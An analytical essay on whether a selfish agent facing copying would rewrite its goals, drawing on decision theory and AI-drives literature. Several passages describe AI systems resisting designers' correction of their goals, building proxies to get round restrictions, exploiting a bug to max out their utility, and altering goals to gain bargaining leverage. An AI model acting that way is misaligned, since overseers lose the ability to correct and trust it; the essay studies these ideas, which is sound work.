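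Rewinding also leads to concern for everyone only if the agent began with it. An agent that has always valued its own perceptions would be just as selfish after rewinding. One commenter under Wei Dai's post described how evolution could produce selfishness from random preferences. In the commenter's example, each phoenix dies when it produces a single descendant, so it has no relatives to protect, and it can spend effort on raising or lowering anybody's chances of survival. After a few generations, the survivors are those who help themselves and perhaps a few small groups who help one another. The groups tend to break down when a member dies or when help goes to the wrong bird. If human selfishness arose like this, people may have no earlier concern for everyone to return to.

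Another commenter asked whether people's values are selfish at all. People may instead implicitly and falsely assume that other people's experiences aren't as "real" as their own, and correcting that mistake would make them care about everyone without changing their values. The commenter compared this to a paperclip-making machine, which one could describe as wanting staples but having a fixed belief that whatever produces the most paperclips also produces the most staples. The commenter suspected that choosing between such descriptions is partly a moral judgment. If Al fully accepts that a stranger's pain is as real as his own and still doesn't care about it, he has no such mistake to correct.

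### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism seems to offer a shorter route, because it derives concern for everyone from ordinary choice under risk. He asked how someone would rank societies if he had to live in one of them without knowing who he would be. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, separates the argument into steps:

1. A moral judgment is an impartial one.
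2. To judge impartially is to judge as if in complete ignorance of one's own position.
3. Someone in complete ignorance should act as if he had the same chance of being in each position.
4. With *n* people, each position then has a chance of 1/*n*, so by the standard theory of choice under risk he should value a society at (1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ, which is the average utility of its members.

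Mongin thinks that impartiality does not logically require ignorance, and that ignorance does not logically require equal chances. Equal chances depend on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours any of them. There are famous objections to this principle. Judges who reject it could use their own probabilities, but each might then weight people differently. People's different tastes are another difficulty. Harsanyi's judge must imagine having each person's tastes as well as his income, and judges who disagree about how such lives compare will arrive at different rankings. Mongin finds that Harsanyi does not adequately defend the assumption that judges would agree.

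Both difficulties nearly disappear when the people are copies. Copies have the same tastes, at least at first. Elga's argument also gives two copies who wake up in identical rooms a much better reason to think their chances are equal. Harsanyi's reasoning is therefore a good argument for maximising the average welfare of a fixed number of copies. Al already does something close to this if he expects to wake up as either man and cares about what he will experience.

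The argument is much harder to extend to strangers. Suppose Al's two copies will live among eight strangers, and Al can choose a rule for the group.

| Rule | Welfare of each copy | Welfare of each stranger | Average for the copies | Average for all ten | Welfare of the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 2 |

Harsanyi's judge chooses C, because under C a one in ten chance of being each person is worth 3.4. A selfish Al chooses A, because he knows he has no chance of waking up as a stranger and so doesn't risk getting what a stranger would get under A.

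Even people who accept ignorance as a starting point need not choose by the average. In John Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences, and that they share certain fundamental interests. Rawls did not let them assume equal chances of being anyone, and as Harsanyi explains, he judged a society's economic performance mainly by how well its worst-off members do. By that standard, rule B is best. Weithman (2025) argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that the equal-chance assumption is untenable, in reply to a newer form of utilitarianism defended by Lara Buchak.

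A predecessor doesn't have to take a side, because he can refuse to ignore the fact that he will be one of the two copies. Harsanyi was describing what he called "nonegoistic impersonal judgments of preference", and someone making such a judgment should ignore that fact. But Al is trying to get what he selfishly wants, and it is the most useful fact he has. If he ignored it and gave his copies a goal that added up everyone's welfare, a copy who could either keep 1 unit or give a stranger 2 would give. Al, who puts a weight of 0.5 on each copy, values keeping at 0.5 and giving at 0.

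He could still have reasons to include strangers. He might already care about them somewhat, and he can then give them as much weight in his new goals as he gives them now. Or they might offer to include his copies in their goals if he includes them in his, and the bargain might leave him better off. But he could have had either reason even if he were not going to be copied.

The argument would be stronger for an agent who really hadn't known who it was. If people were born fully rational but didn't know who they were, as Armstrong imagined, a selfish member of the group of ten could give herself one chance in ten of being each person. Rule C would then be worth 3.4 to her and rule A only 2, so she would have a selfish reason to commit to C before finding out who she was. Al has never been in that position. The newly started program in cousin_it's proposal comes closer, because it doesn't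 yet know which copy it is. But if it knows its own code, it knows it must be one of the agents running that code, so its ignorance gives it a reason to care about its copies but no reason to care about anyone else.

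## Does an agent's interest in keeping its goals count against the rewrite?

Al has to replace his current goal whichever of these goals he gives his copies. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2007) made the well-known argument that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their goals from modification, which implies that a capable agent would refuse to make this change. The argument doesn't depend on how an agent works and hardly depends on what it wants, so it should apply to a selfish agent that expects to be copied.

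### Why agents protect their goals

An agent that can change its goals will judge the change as it would any other action, by the goals it has at the time. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that might pick up the goal of burning books through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. It would then destroy the things it used to protect, so if it considers the change beforehand, while it still loves books, it will refuse. A change of goals also affects everything the agent does afterwards, so even a subtle one can do great harm by its present standard.

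Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because an agent has to store its goals physically. A goal may be about the stored goal itself. For example, if an agent wants its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible, its best option is to replace the function. An agent with a very large utility function might also delete parts it expects never to use, to save storage space.

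The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, involves conflict. Suppose an agent would lose 10 units if attacked and another 3 if it retaliated. An opponent who knows that the agent only wants to limit its losses will expect no retaliation, and may attack. If the agent gives itself a desire for revenge and can prove this to the opponent, the opponent may leave it alone. The agent then avoids both losses.

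A fork isn't one of these exceptions. Al's reason for changing his goal has nothing to do with storage space or deterrence, and his goal is about pleasure rather than which goals he has.

### Looking ahead to one's own changes

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds only for agents that look ahead in a particular way. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world, chooses the goal it will have at the next step, and receives an observation. Its goal is a utility function that gives every history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores over time, multiplying each by a factor *γ*, less than 1, once for each step of delay.

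Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the goal it will have by then, so it does best by adopting a goal that gives every history a score of 1. If *γ* is 0.9, its total is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible, whatever happens in the world.

An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goal but assumes it will keep following its present plan even if it changes that goal. It therefore doesn't care whether it changes its goal, and may damage itself by accident.

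A *realistic* agent also uses its present goal, but it foresees how a new goal would change its later choices. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best policy for its goal, any later policy it adopts will serve that goal equally well in the situations it actually reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as ones that let it compute faster.

In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, but a realistic agent doesn't. The realistic agent judges the change by its current goal of winning, and after the change it would have no reason to play well.

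Everitt and colleagues conclude that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. If the agent's designers chose the wrong goal, an agent that meets both conditions will resist their attempts to correct it.

The model gives an agent only one successor. Suppose we add the fork from Wei Dai's example and let Al, who cares equally about both men, choose the goal they will wake up with.

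| Kind of predecessor | Goal it gives the copies | Value it expects | Value by its present goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | One that anything satisfies | The highest possible | 0.5 or 1, depending on what the copy happens to do |
| Ignorant | Any, because it thinks the goal makes no difference | 1 | 0.5 if it leaves them selfish |
| Realistic | A copy-inclusive goal | 1 | 1 |

The ignorant Al is like someone who makes a resolution and assumes he will keep it. He plans that the copy with the choice will give, and doesn't foresee that a selfish copy will keep. The realistic Al foresees this, so he rewrites his goals. The same foresight that stops a lone agent from changing its goals therefore leads Al to change his.

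This doesn't contradict the theorem. An agent that isn't copied and its successor apply an unchanged utility function to the same history. After copying, there are two histories, and each copy applies the function only to its own. Keeping the function unchanged therefore no longer makes the copies judge outcomes as Al did.

### Keeping the words or keeping the ranking

Someone who writes "the party is tomorrow" has to write "today" the next day to mean the same date. Al's "benefit me" has the same problem as "my country" did for the two nationalists, because it has two referents after the fork. The two men need new words, such as "benefit both of us", to keep ranking outcomes as Al did.

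People rarely notice the difference, because with only one future, keeping the same words normally keeps the same ranking. Let *m*, *t* and *w* be Al's pleasure on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. On Monday he wants *m* + *t* + *w* to be as large as possible. On Tuesday "my future pleasure" covers only *t* + *w*, but he can no longer change *m*, so he still ranks his remaining options as he would have on Monday. Now suppose Al is about to fork, and let *a* be the pleasure of the man who will wake in his bed and *b* the pleasure of the other man. Before the fork, Al wants *a* + *b* to be large. Afterwards, if the man in the bed keeps the old words, he wants only *a* to be large, so he won't raise *b* by 2 even though he still can.

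Omohundro's argument favours keeping the ranking. He describes a utility function as a weighting of how desirable different outcomes are, and an agent protects it because it wants those outcomes. He also expects agents to clarify their goals before they modify themselves. Designers may have buried the goals in a complicated algorithm, and an agent's later versions will make their own changes, which can serve its present goals only if it has made those goals clear. Al's goal is unclear in this way because he has never had to decide whether "me" means whoever has his body or everybody who remembers his life. If he leaves that decision to his copies, each can decide in his own favour.

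Omohundro predicts that even a chess-playing robot would try to copy itself onto other machines. If the robot wanted a lot of good chess to be played, its copies would agree about what to do. But if it wanted to win its own games, two copies playing each other would each want the other to lose, although neither had changed its goal.

For a predecessor who cares about both copies, the interest in keeping its goals therefore supports the rewrite. Its successors need different selfish values "in order to preserve the same overall values", as Armstrong put it. The changes needed depend on how much the predecessor cares about each copy. If Al cares only about the man in his own bed, that man can keep the words "benefit me", and only the duplicate's goal needs new wording.

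In a footnote to his 2017 paper, Armstrong goes further and says that "selfishness is not a stable concept", because agents who can change their definition of it will want to. He infers this from the confusion over what selfishness means, since physically and psychologically selfish agents make different bets. But the existence of several definitions doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to switch, because an agent who already has one definition will judge the others by it. An agent has a reason to switch when its definition produces one ranking now and a conflicting one later, as "me" does before and after a fork. The physically selfish Jack had no such reason when he considered the ticket on heads, because he would pay the same price for it before and after learning that he was in Room 1.

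### Could the predecessor want selfish copies?

Some commenters on *SUDT*, a LessWrong post in which the user Benja sets out a simplified version of updateless decision theory, doubted that a selfish agent would change its goals. The discussion began when Wei Dai remarked that the updateless theory is incompatible with selfishness, because copies of an updateless agent would agree about how much each of them matters. One commenter asked how an AI that could modify itself could stay selfish if selfishness was inconsistent on reflection. The replies offered several possible reasons, including that selfish copies might find a way to cooperate fully.

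The agent might also value being selfish, or value there being selfish agents in the world. Suppose Al puts an extra value of *s* on his copies being selfish, in the same units as their pleasure. Leaving them selfish is then worth 0.5 + *s* to him and the rewrite is worth 1, so he should leave them alone if *s* is above 0.5. If the copies would face a hundred such choices, *s* would have to be above 50.

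An agent can coherently want to keep its goals for their own sake. This preference resembles the first of Omohundro's exceptions, since it is about which goals the agent has and not only about what they achieve. But it isn't part of ordinary selfishness. A man can want all the chocolate for himself without wanting to be someone who wants that, and Al may never have thought about whether his selfishness is worth keeping.

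Al might instead just find altering his own motives repulsive. This is a weaker obstacle, because he could get the same result without a rewrite, for example by asking a trustee to choose between the two outcomes. Similarly, Omohundro expects that if designers gave an AI system a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build a proxy to do what it couldn't do itself.

Another suggestion was that a selfish agent might be somewhat altruistic toward its future selves and want them to be free to follow their own selfish preferences, as a parent might with grown-up children. However, the two men's preferences conflict. If the copy with the choice keeps the 1 unit, he gets what he wants and the other man doesn't. After a rewrite, both men want the 2 units handed over, and both get their wish. One could object that satisfying people by first changing what they want is cheating, but someone who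 feels strongly about this would again be valuing something besides how much pleasure the copies get.

The agent might also keep its goals out of laziness. That is a good reason only if the agent is unlikely to be copied or its copies would gain little from each other's generosity.

The strangest reason was that an agent might worry about its own existence. It may itself be a selfish successor of an earlier agent that reasoned the same way, and if agents of its kind always prevented selfish successors, it might never have existed. Al has little cause to worry about this, because he has no reason to think that he came from a fork. Even an agent that had such a reason would need to worry only if it believed that a copy with different goals was a different individual, since a rewrite changes what the copies want and not how many there are.

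Another commenter denied that a predecessor could coherently want copy A to care only about A and copy B to care only about B. The commenter argued that this wish would have to be a preference about which goals agents have, rather than about what happens in the world, and that it would have to outweigh everything else at stake. The predecessor will want both copies to care about whatever it cares about in the world.

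When two selfish copies rank a pair of outcomes in opposite orders, at least one of them must disagree with Al, unless Al has no preference between the outcomes. In Wei Dai's example, one copy can either keep 1 unit or let the other have 2. If Al prefers that the other gets the 2, he doesn't want the first copy to be selfish, because it would keep the 1. If he prefers that the first keeps the 1, he doesn't want the second to be selfish, because it would take the 2 if it ever got to choose.

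The reply answers anyone who thinks that selfishness by itself gives Al a reason to want selfish copies, but not someone who values selfishness for its own sake. Updateless decision theory allows an agent to have that value. When a commenter suggested that the theory might need a rule against selfish goals, Benja answered that an agent's values are part of the problem it faces and that a decision theory shouldn't constrain them.

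### Changing goals to influence others

The reply also does not account for the possibility that other agents will react to the copies' goals. If they do, a predecessor might want its successors to have goals quite unlike its own. MacIntosh's *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992) had already discussed situations in which a person's preferences, beliefs or intentions affect how other people choose.

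In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström build on Omohundro's third exception. They argue that an artificial general intelligence that isn't powerful enough to ignore other agents will probably change its goals to bargain better. In one of their examples, an AI promises to reward a woman called Alice if she is nice to it. Her being nice is worth 5 to the AI, and giving the reward would take away 2. Once she has been nice, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and isn't nice, so the AI gets 0 instead of 3. If it had visibly given itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, she would have believed it.

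Miller and colleagues argue that changing its goal can be part of an agent's best behaviour, judged by the old goal. This seems paradoxical, because the agent should be able to adopt the better behaviour and keep the old goal. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless your goals change. Acting differently while keeping your goals won't help, because the villain looks at the goals.

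They list three conditions that should hold in most cases where an AI wants to change its goals. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly. They think the first condition will probably hold only if the other two do.

Al meets only the first. The generous copy hands over the 2 units whether or not anyone can see what he wants. Miller and colleagues reason that changing an agent's goals sets its future self against its present one, so the agent needs something in return, such as better treatment. That is true of their usual example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, because its successors would go on making paperclips if it kept its goal. But a selfish agent that keeps its goal before a fork sets its successors against itself.

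The two reasons for changing goals can also conflict. In another of their examples, two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing from each other. Suppose Al gives himself this trait to help his copies bargain with strangers, and the copies then have to split $100 between themselves. They will get nothing, which Al values at $0. If copies without the trait split the money equally, Al would value the result at 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $50 = $50. He should therefore write an exception for copies into the trait.

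An agent that changes its goals for the sake of a bargain may lose control of how they change later. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To win each other's trust, both adopt a goal that gives half its weight to each product. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, and giving in would leave no paperclips and 30 thumbtacks. By the shared goal, war is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 and giving in is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15, so they give in. The former paperclip maximiser has agreed to both changes and is now opposed to paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

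The agent could have protected itself by adding a clause to the shared goal to rule out any further change that would be worse by its original goal. But its ally might then have trusted it less, because a goal that still depends on an older one is easier to abandon.

Al doesn't need such a clause if he gives his copies exactly his own ranking of outcomes. Any later change they consider an improvement would also seem like one to him if he knew what they know. He would need the clause if he had bargained with a stranger and included the stranger's welfare in the new goal.

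### Which agents have no wish to change

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for agents that would leave themselves unchanged. They treat an agent as a collection of moments, each containing one decision. The agent at one moment *trusts* the agent at another if it wouldn't prefer to modify that other agent, given the opportunity. A set of properties *tiles* if agents who have it trust their own later moments, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

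Their simplest theorem is about an agent that uses a version of updateless decision theory to choose a whole policy at once. If a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, because some other policy produces the same behaviour without self-modification. For example, a robot could solder its own circuits so that it will turn left tomorrow, or it could pretend to solder them and turn left anyway. The two policies are equally good because they look the same from outside.

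An agent that follows an earlier version of the theory chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on each of two tries. It always knows which try it is on, but on the second it doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is a chance *q* that its other choice is green, green is worth 10*q* and red is worth 5(1 − *q*). It presses red if *q* is below one third, even though always pressing green would be best. This agent could gain by turning itself into one that chooses whole policies.

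Demski and colleagues prove that the earlier version also doesn't want to modify itself if it never faces coordination problems of this kind. They then prove a more realistic theorem, in which the agent doesn't know what it will do later but knows the rule it will use to choose. This theorem needs more assumptions. For instance, each modification can change only one later action, and the agent mustn't underestimate how good its later choices will be.

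None of these theorems covers selfish copies, because they all use a single utility function *u* and a single set of prior probabilities for every observation the agent might make. The man who reads Al's number on his door wants *a* to be large, and the man who reads the other number wants *b* to be large, so no single *u* describes them both. They also don't trust each other in Demski and colleagues' sense. If one of them can either keep 1 unit or give the other 2, the other would modify him so that he gives, and so would Al on the evening before.

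The theorems allow goals with fixed weights, such as "0.5*a* + 0.5*b*" or "the welfare of the man in Al's bed". Al's copies could therefore satisfy the assumptions after a rewrite, and as updateless agents they would not want to undo it. An updateless agent that starts with such a goal doesn't need the rewrite. Demski and colleagues compare the updateless theory to maximising welfare across all of an agent's possible selves.

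The assumption that only outward behaviour matters also fails for Miller and colleagues' villain, who rewards certain goals and not the behaviour they lead to. It fails, too, for an Al who values selfishness for its own sake, since he would care what his copies wanted even if it made no difference to how they acted. But it can hold for Alice, if she cares only whether the AI will pay. An updateless AI that can show her its policy would pay her after she had been nice, because it would have chosen that policy beforehand, so it could earn her trust without acquiring a dislike of breaking promises.

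## Can the copies stay selfish and still cooperate?

An updateless AI could win Alice's trust without changing its goals. Al's copies might likewise help each other while staying selfish, and Al would then gain less from rewriting his goals. How much less depends on when each copy chooses and what he knows by then. Three versions of Wei Dai's choice, between 1 unit for oneself and 2 for the other copy, illustrate this.

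### Both copies choose at once

In the first version, both men have the choice, and neither finds out what the other did until both have chosen. The table shows what each man gets.

| What he does | If the other man keeps | If the other man gives |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps | 1 | 3 |
| Gives | 0 | 2 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each man gets 1 unit more by keeping, whatever the other does, but both would rather both give than both keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a similar example. Bill has a blue cap and prefers a red one, while Rose has a red cap and prefers a blue one. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other, and each would most like to have both.

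A causal decision theorist keeps. If he thinks his copy will give with probability *p*, keeping is worth 1 + 2*p* to him and giving is worth 2*p*. His choice has no effect on *p*, so keeping is always better by 1. His copy reasons the same way, so both keep and each gets 1.

An evidential decision theorist needs two probabilities, because his own choice is evidence about the other man's. Let *q* be the chance that the other man gives if he gives, and *r* the chance that the other man gives if he keeps. Giving is worth 2*q* and keeping is worth 1 + 2*r*, so he gives when

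*q* − *r* > ½.

For exact copies in matching rooms, *q* is almost 1 and *r* is almost 0, so both give and each gets 2. If the copies have diverged and make the same choice with probability *m*, then *q* = *m* and *r* = 1 − *m*, and they give only when *m* is above 0.75.

With more copies, a weaker resemblance can be enough for cooperation. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people receive the same letter. Each can either cooperate, which gives every other participant $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. The participants care only about their own money, but they know from the letter that they think alike. If all of them cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if all of them defect, each gets $5. Oesterheld argues that they should cooperate if they think similarly enough. If cooperating raises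 the chance that each of the others will cooperate by *d*, it brings in an expected $38*d* and costs $5, so it pays when *d* is above about 0.13.

Under some versions of updateless decision theory, agents cooperate only if they match much more closely. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* compares a version in which the agent considers what its own calculation would bring about with one in which it considers what the result is evidence of. Real agents can only approximate an ideal theory, and two agents who approximate it differently no longer perform the same calculation. Under the first version, neither agent's choice then affects the other's, so both defect. Under the second, each choice is still evidence about the other, so agents who are similar enough cooperate.

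Cooperation based on resemblance can also fail because of timing. Suppose the duplicate chooses first, and the man in Al's bed sees that the duplicate has given. He can now get 3 by keeping or 2 by giving. He already knows what the duplicate chose, so his own choice can't be evidence about it, and he keeps. The duplicate can foresee this, so he keeps too.

A predecessor also can't be sure that its copies will keep using the decision rule they inherit. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment with Kimi K2.6, a language model made by Moonshot. In the training tasks, two instances of the model each decided, in effect, whether to give up one point so that the other would get two. The researchers graded each answer by its average score against the other answers in its group, and reinforced answers that scored above the group's average.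 If half the answers in a large group cooperate, a cooperative answer scores 0 and a defecting one scores 1. Training therefore favours defecting, although every answer would score 1 if they all cooperated. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. The researchers stress that their setting was very simplified and that they have shown only that the effect is possible.

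Rewriting the goals makes the copies' decision rule much less important. If each man wants to maximize the two men's total pleasure, he values the outcomes at 2 if both keep, 3 if one gives and 4 if both give. Giving adds 1 whatever the other man does, so even a causal decision theorist will give, and so will someone who has already seen the other man's choice.

*UDT as a Nash equilibrium* shows more generally that if players with the same utility function all follow updateless decision theory, they get the highest possible expected utility, and none of them could do better by switching alone. Players in the prisoner's dilemma value the same outcome differently, so this result doesn't apply to them unless the agent changes its goals before it is copied so that all the copies have the same utility function.

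### A coin decides who chooses

In the second version, a coin toss after the men wake up decides which one of them gets to choose. Without an agreement, whoever gets the choice will keep the unit, so each man gets 0.5 units on average. Their resemblance doesn't help after the toss, because the other man has no choice to make.

Before the toss, the two men could sign a contract that obliges whoever gets the choice to give. This doubles each man's expected payoff to 1 unit, so both have a selfish reason to sign, whichever decision theory they follow. A court or trustee must be able to enforce the contract, since the man who gets the choice could gain 1 unit by breaking it. Any penalty above 1 unit will stop him. He can't buy his way out, because the other man would want at least 2 units to release him, and being released is worth only 1 to him.

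The coin doesn't have to be fair. If one man has a chance *a* of getting the choice, he expects 2(1 − *a*) with the contract and *a* without it, so he signs if *a* is below two thirds. By the same reasoning, the other man signs if *a* is above one third. If *a* is 0.8, the first man refuses because he expects 0.4 with the contract and 0.8 without it. The contract would raise the other man's expectation from 0.2 to 1.6, so he could pay the first man to sign if he had anything to pay with.

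### The chooser already knows

In the third version, which is Wei Dai's original example, one man knows from the start that he has the choice. He would lose 1 unit and gain nothing under a contract to give, so he refuses to sign.

Al can still get what he wants if he acts before the fork. He could leave a bond with a trustee, worth 1.5 units to the copy who has the choice. The trustee would return the bond to that copy if he gives and dispose of it if he keeps. The copy would then end up with 1.5 units if he gives but only 1 if he keeps, so he gives. Any bond worth more than 1 unit would work, and Al pays only the trustee's fee because the copy gets the bond back.

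The terms of the bond matter because both men can claim to be Al. If the trustee split the returned bond equally between them, the man with the choice would get back only 0.75. He would rather keep his 1 unit, so the bond would have to be worth more than 2. He must also know that the bond exists. Al can't rely on a promise because selfish copies want different things, but a bond gives the copy something he wants for himself.

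A fixed bond can also produce the wrong result. If the gift turned out to be worth only 0.4 to the other man, the bond would still make the chooser give it, and Al would value the gift at 0.2 when he could have had 0.5. If the chooser keeps the gift, the trustee could instead charge him whatever the other man loses by not getting it. A selfish copy would then give exactly when the gift was worth more to the other man than to himself, just as a copy who cared about the total would.

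But the trustee would have to observe every dealing between the copies and measure their pleasure. Al would also have to set aside more than 100 units in bonds if one copy faced a hundred choices between keeping 1 unit and giving the other copy 2. A single rewrite of Al's goals would cover all of those choices.

The table shows how Al, who cares equally about both men, values the result in each version. The evidential decision theorists choose without seeing what the other man does.

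| Version | Causal decision theorists alone | Evidential decision theorists alone | With a contract between the copies | With a bond from Al | After a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A coin decides who chooses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The chooser already knows | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A rewrite is most useful when one copy knows his advantage before the two can make an agreement, and Al can't arrange a bond. For example, he might not foresee the choice, or he might have nothing to leave with a trustee. In the other two versions, he needs a rewrite only if his copies can't enforce a contract and won't cooperate without one.

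### What a common ancestor would want

Armstrong asks how agents who can't interact could cooperate even if they weren't identical. He imagines a mystical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with each other. A causal decision theorist would refuse the brand, because taking it wouldn't cause anybody else to cooperate. But Armstrong says that if the agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would clearly want all of them to take every such brand they could get.

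Al is that ancestor. In the first version, he values the result at 2 if both men bear the brand and at 1 if neither does. But branding both is his best option only if he is fairly impartial. If only the other man gives, Al's favourite gets 3 units and the other man gets nothing. Al values this at 3*w*, where *w* is the weight he gives his favourite, so he prefers it to mutual giving when *w* is above two thirds.

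Since there are no such brands, Armstrong proposes that agents accept certain beliefs about how their decisions are related. A *linking* is a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will decide alike". A linking is *self-confirming* if the agents make it true by believing it. In the first version, two men who believe they will decide alike compare 2 units for giving with 1 for keeping. Both give, which makes their belief true. If they instead believe they will decide differently, each expects 0 from giving and 3 from keeping, so both keep and the belief is false.

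An agent who follows Armstrong's theory will accept a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same. Causal decision theorists can also be said to accept a self-confirming linking, namely that the other agent will choose as if the two decisions were independent.

The agents needn't be exact copies. In one of Armstrong's examples, each of two agents has a 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because of its colour. They can still link their decisions at any price where the extra 5p wouldn't change what they do.

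Armstrong's theory has no rule for how agents in different positions should divide what they gain by cooperating. Each may want the larger share, so they have to negotiate, and Armstrong considers the theory incomplete without an agreed way to settle the negotiation. Copies who want to maximize their combined pleasure don't have this problem with each other, because they don't mind who gets more.

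Oesterheld argues that agents whose decisions are correlated should solve the problem in much the same way. To gain as much as possible from cooperation, they should all maximise the same weighted sum of their goals. Selfish copies who cooperated this thoroughly would act very much like copies with a copy-inclusive goal.

They would even help copies who couldn't help them in return. Suppose three copies stand in a circle, and each can keep 1 unit or give 2 to the man on his left. Nobody can repay the man who helps him, but if they all choose alike, each gets 2 if they all give and 1 if they all keep. But a selfish copy has a reason to give only if he can gain from somebody else's choice. In the third version of Wei Dai's example, the man with the choice has nothing to gain, because the other man has no decision that could be linked to his.

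### Do stable goals add anything else?

Participants in an online discussion disagreed about why an agent should stop its goals from diverging. One argued that the agent's present goals are a reasonable compromise between its possible future selves, so keeping them would secure trades that benefit all of those selves. Another replied that if the selves follow evidential decision theory, those who could all gain from a trade are probably similar enough to make it even with different goals. This participant thought stable goals would mainly add one-way transfers, from selves with good opportunities to help to selves who are easy to help, and could also change which future selves come to exist.

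The reply is right about the first and third versions. Evidential decision theorists cooperate without new goals when both choose at once, but not when only one can choose and knows it. The second version is harder to classify. Before the coin toss, giving is a trade that both men want, but afterwards it is a one-way transfer. Evidential decision theorists who can't enforce a contract would therefore miss out on a trade that both would have agreed to.

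The participant who replied still approved of one-way transfers and thought they made up most of the benefit of stable goals. Whether they do depends on what happens to the copies. Two copies who live in similar houses and do similar jobs will mostly have something to offer each other, but if one becomes rich and the other falls ill, nearly all the help will go one way.

### When an agent can't rewrite its goals in time

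Suppose Al needs a machine to rewrite his goals, and his copies can reach it only after the fork. A copy who has learned that the choice is his would lose 1 unit by adopting a copy-inclusive goal, so he won't use the machine.

Even if neither man has an advantage, choosing whether to use the machine is itself a prisoner's dilemma. In the first version, a man with the new goal will give, so he gets 2 if the other man has also adopted it and 0 otherwise. If he stays selfish and follows causal decision theory, he will keep, so he gets 3 if the other man has adopted the new goal and 1 otherwise. These are the same payoffs as for giving and keeping, so two causal decision theorists would both decide not to use the machine, although each would like the other to use it. The predecessor doesn't face this dilemma, because one change to his goals affects both men.

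An agent may also be unaware of its copies. This would always be true of AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that considers every world model a computer program could represent. No program could represent AIXI itself. A commenter under *Where do selfish values come from?* argued that AIXI therefore can't find itself in any world it considers, and that all its models of a copy of itself would be wrong. Versions that a computer could run have a similar problem, because they would have to be exponentially larger to model themselves properly. Another commenter objected that asking what AIXI understands is a mistake, since it is only a formal definition of a way of behaving.

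Al's ignorance could have a more ordinary cause. A hospital might scan his brain and, without telling him, build a man from the scan years later. If Al had rewritten his goals after the scan, the new man would still have the old ones.

In other agents, the goals are hard to separate from the rest of the mind. Another commenter under *Where do selfish values come from?* traced human selfishness to people feeling only their own pleasures and pains. Editing a line of text couldn't change that, and surgery might damage much else. A bond suits such an agent better because it works on a selfish copy without access to his mind.

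### Selfish copies among generous ones

If a rewrite reaches only some of the copies, the selfish ones can exploit the others. In the first version, a man who cares about the total gives no matter what the other man does. If the other man is selfish and keeps, the generous man gets 0 and the selfish man gets 3. Al values this at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This is less than the 2 he could have had from two generous copies but more than the 1 he would have had from two selfish causal decision theorists, so he has no reason to wish he had left both men selfish. He would have a reason if he cared only about the generous man, who would have got 1 unit by keeping.

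Copies who cooperate because they are alike can be exploited even if no one's goals change. In a case devised by Wei Dai, two of three players choose as though they controlled every agent who reasons as they do, and the third is a causal decision theorist. Two of the three, chosen at random, play a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing whom they face. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

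Each of the first two players, if randomly picked, is equally likely to face his counterpart or the causal decision theorist. Cooperating is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 to him and defecting is worth 1, so he cooperates. The causal decision theorist defects and gets 6. Anyone choosing the third player would therefore do best to choose a causal decision theorist.

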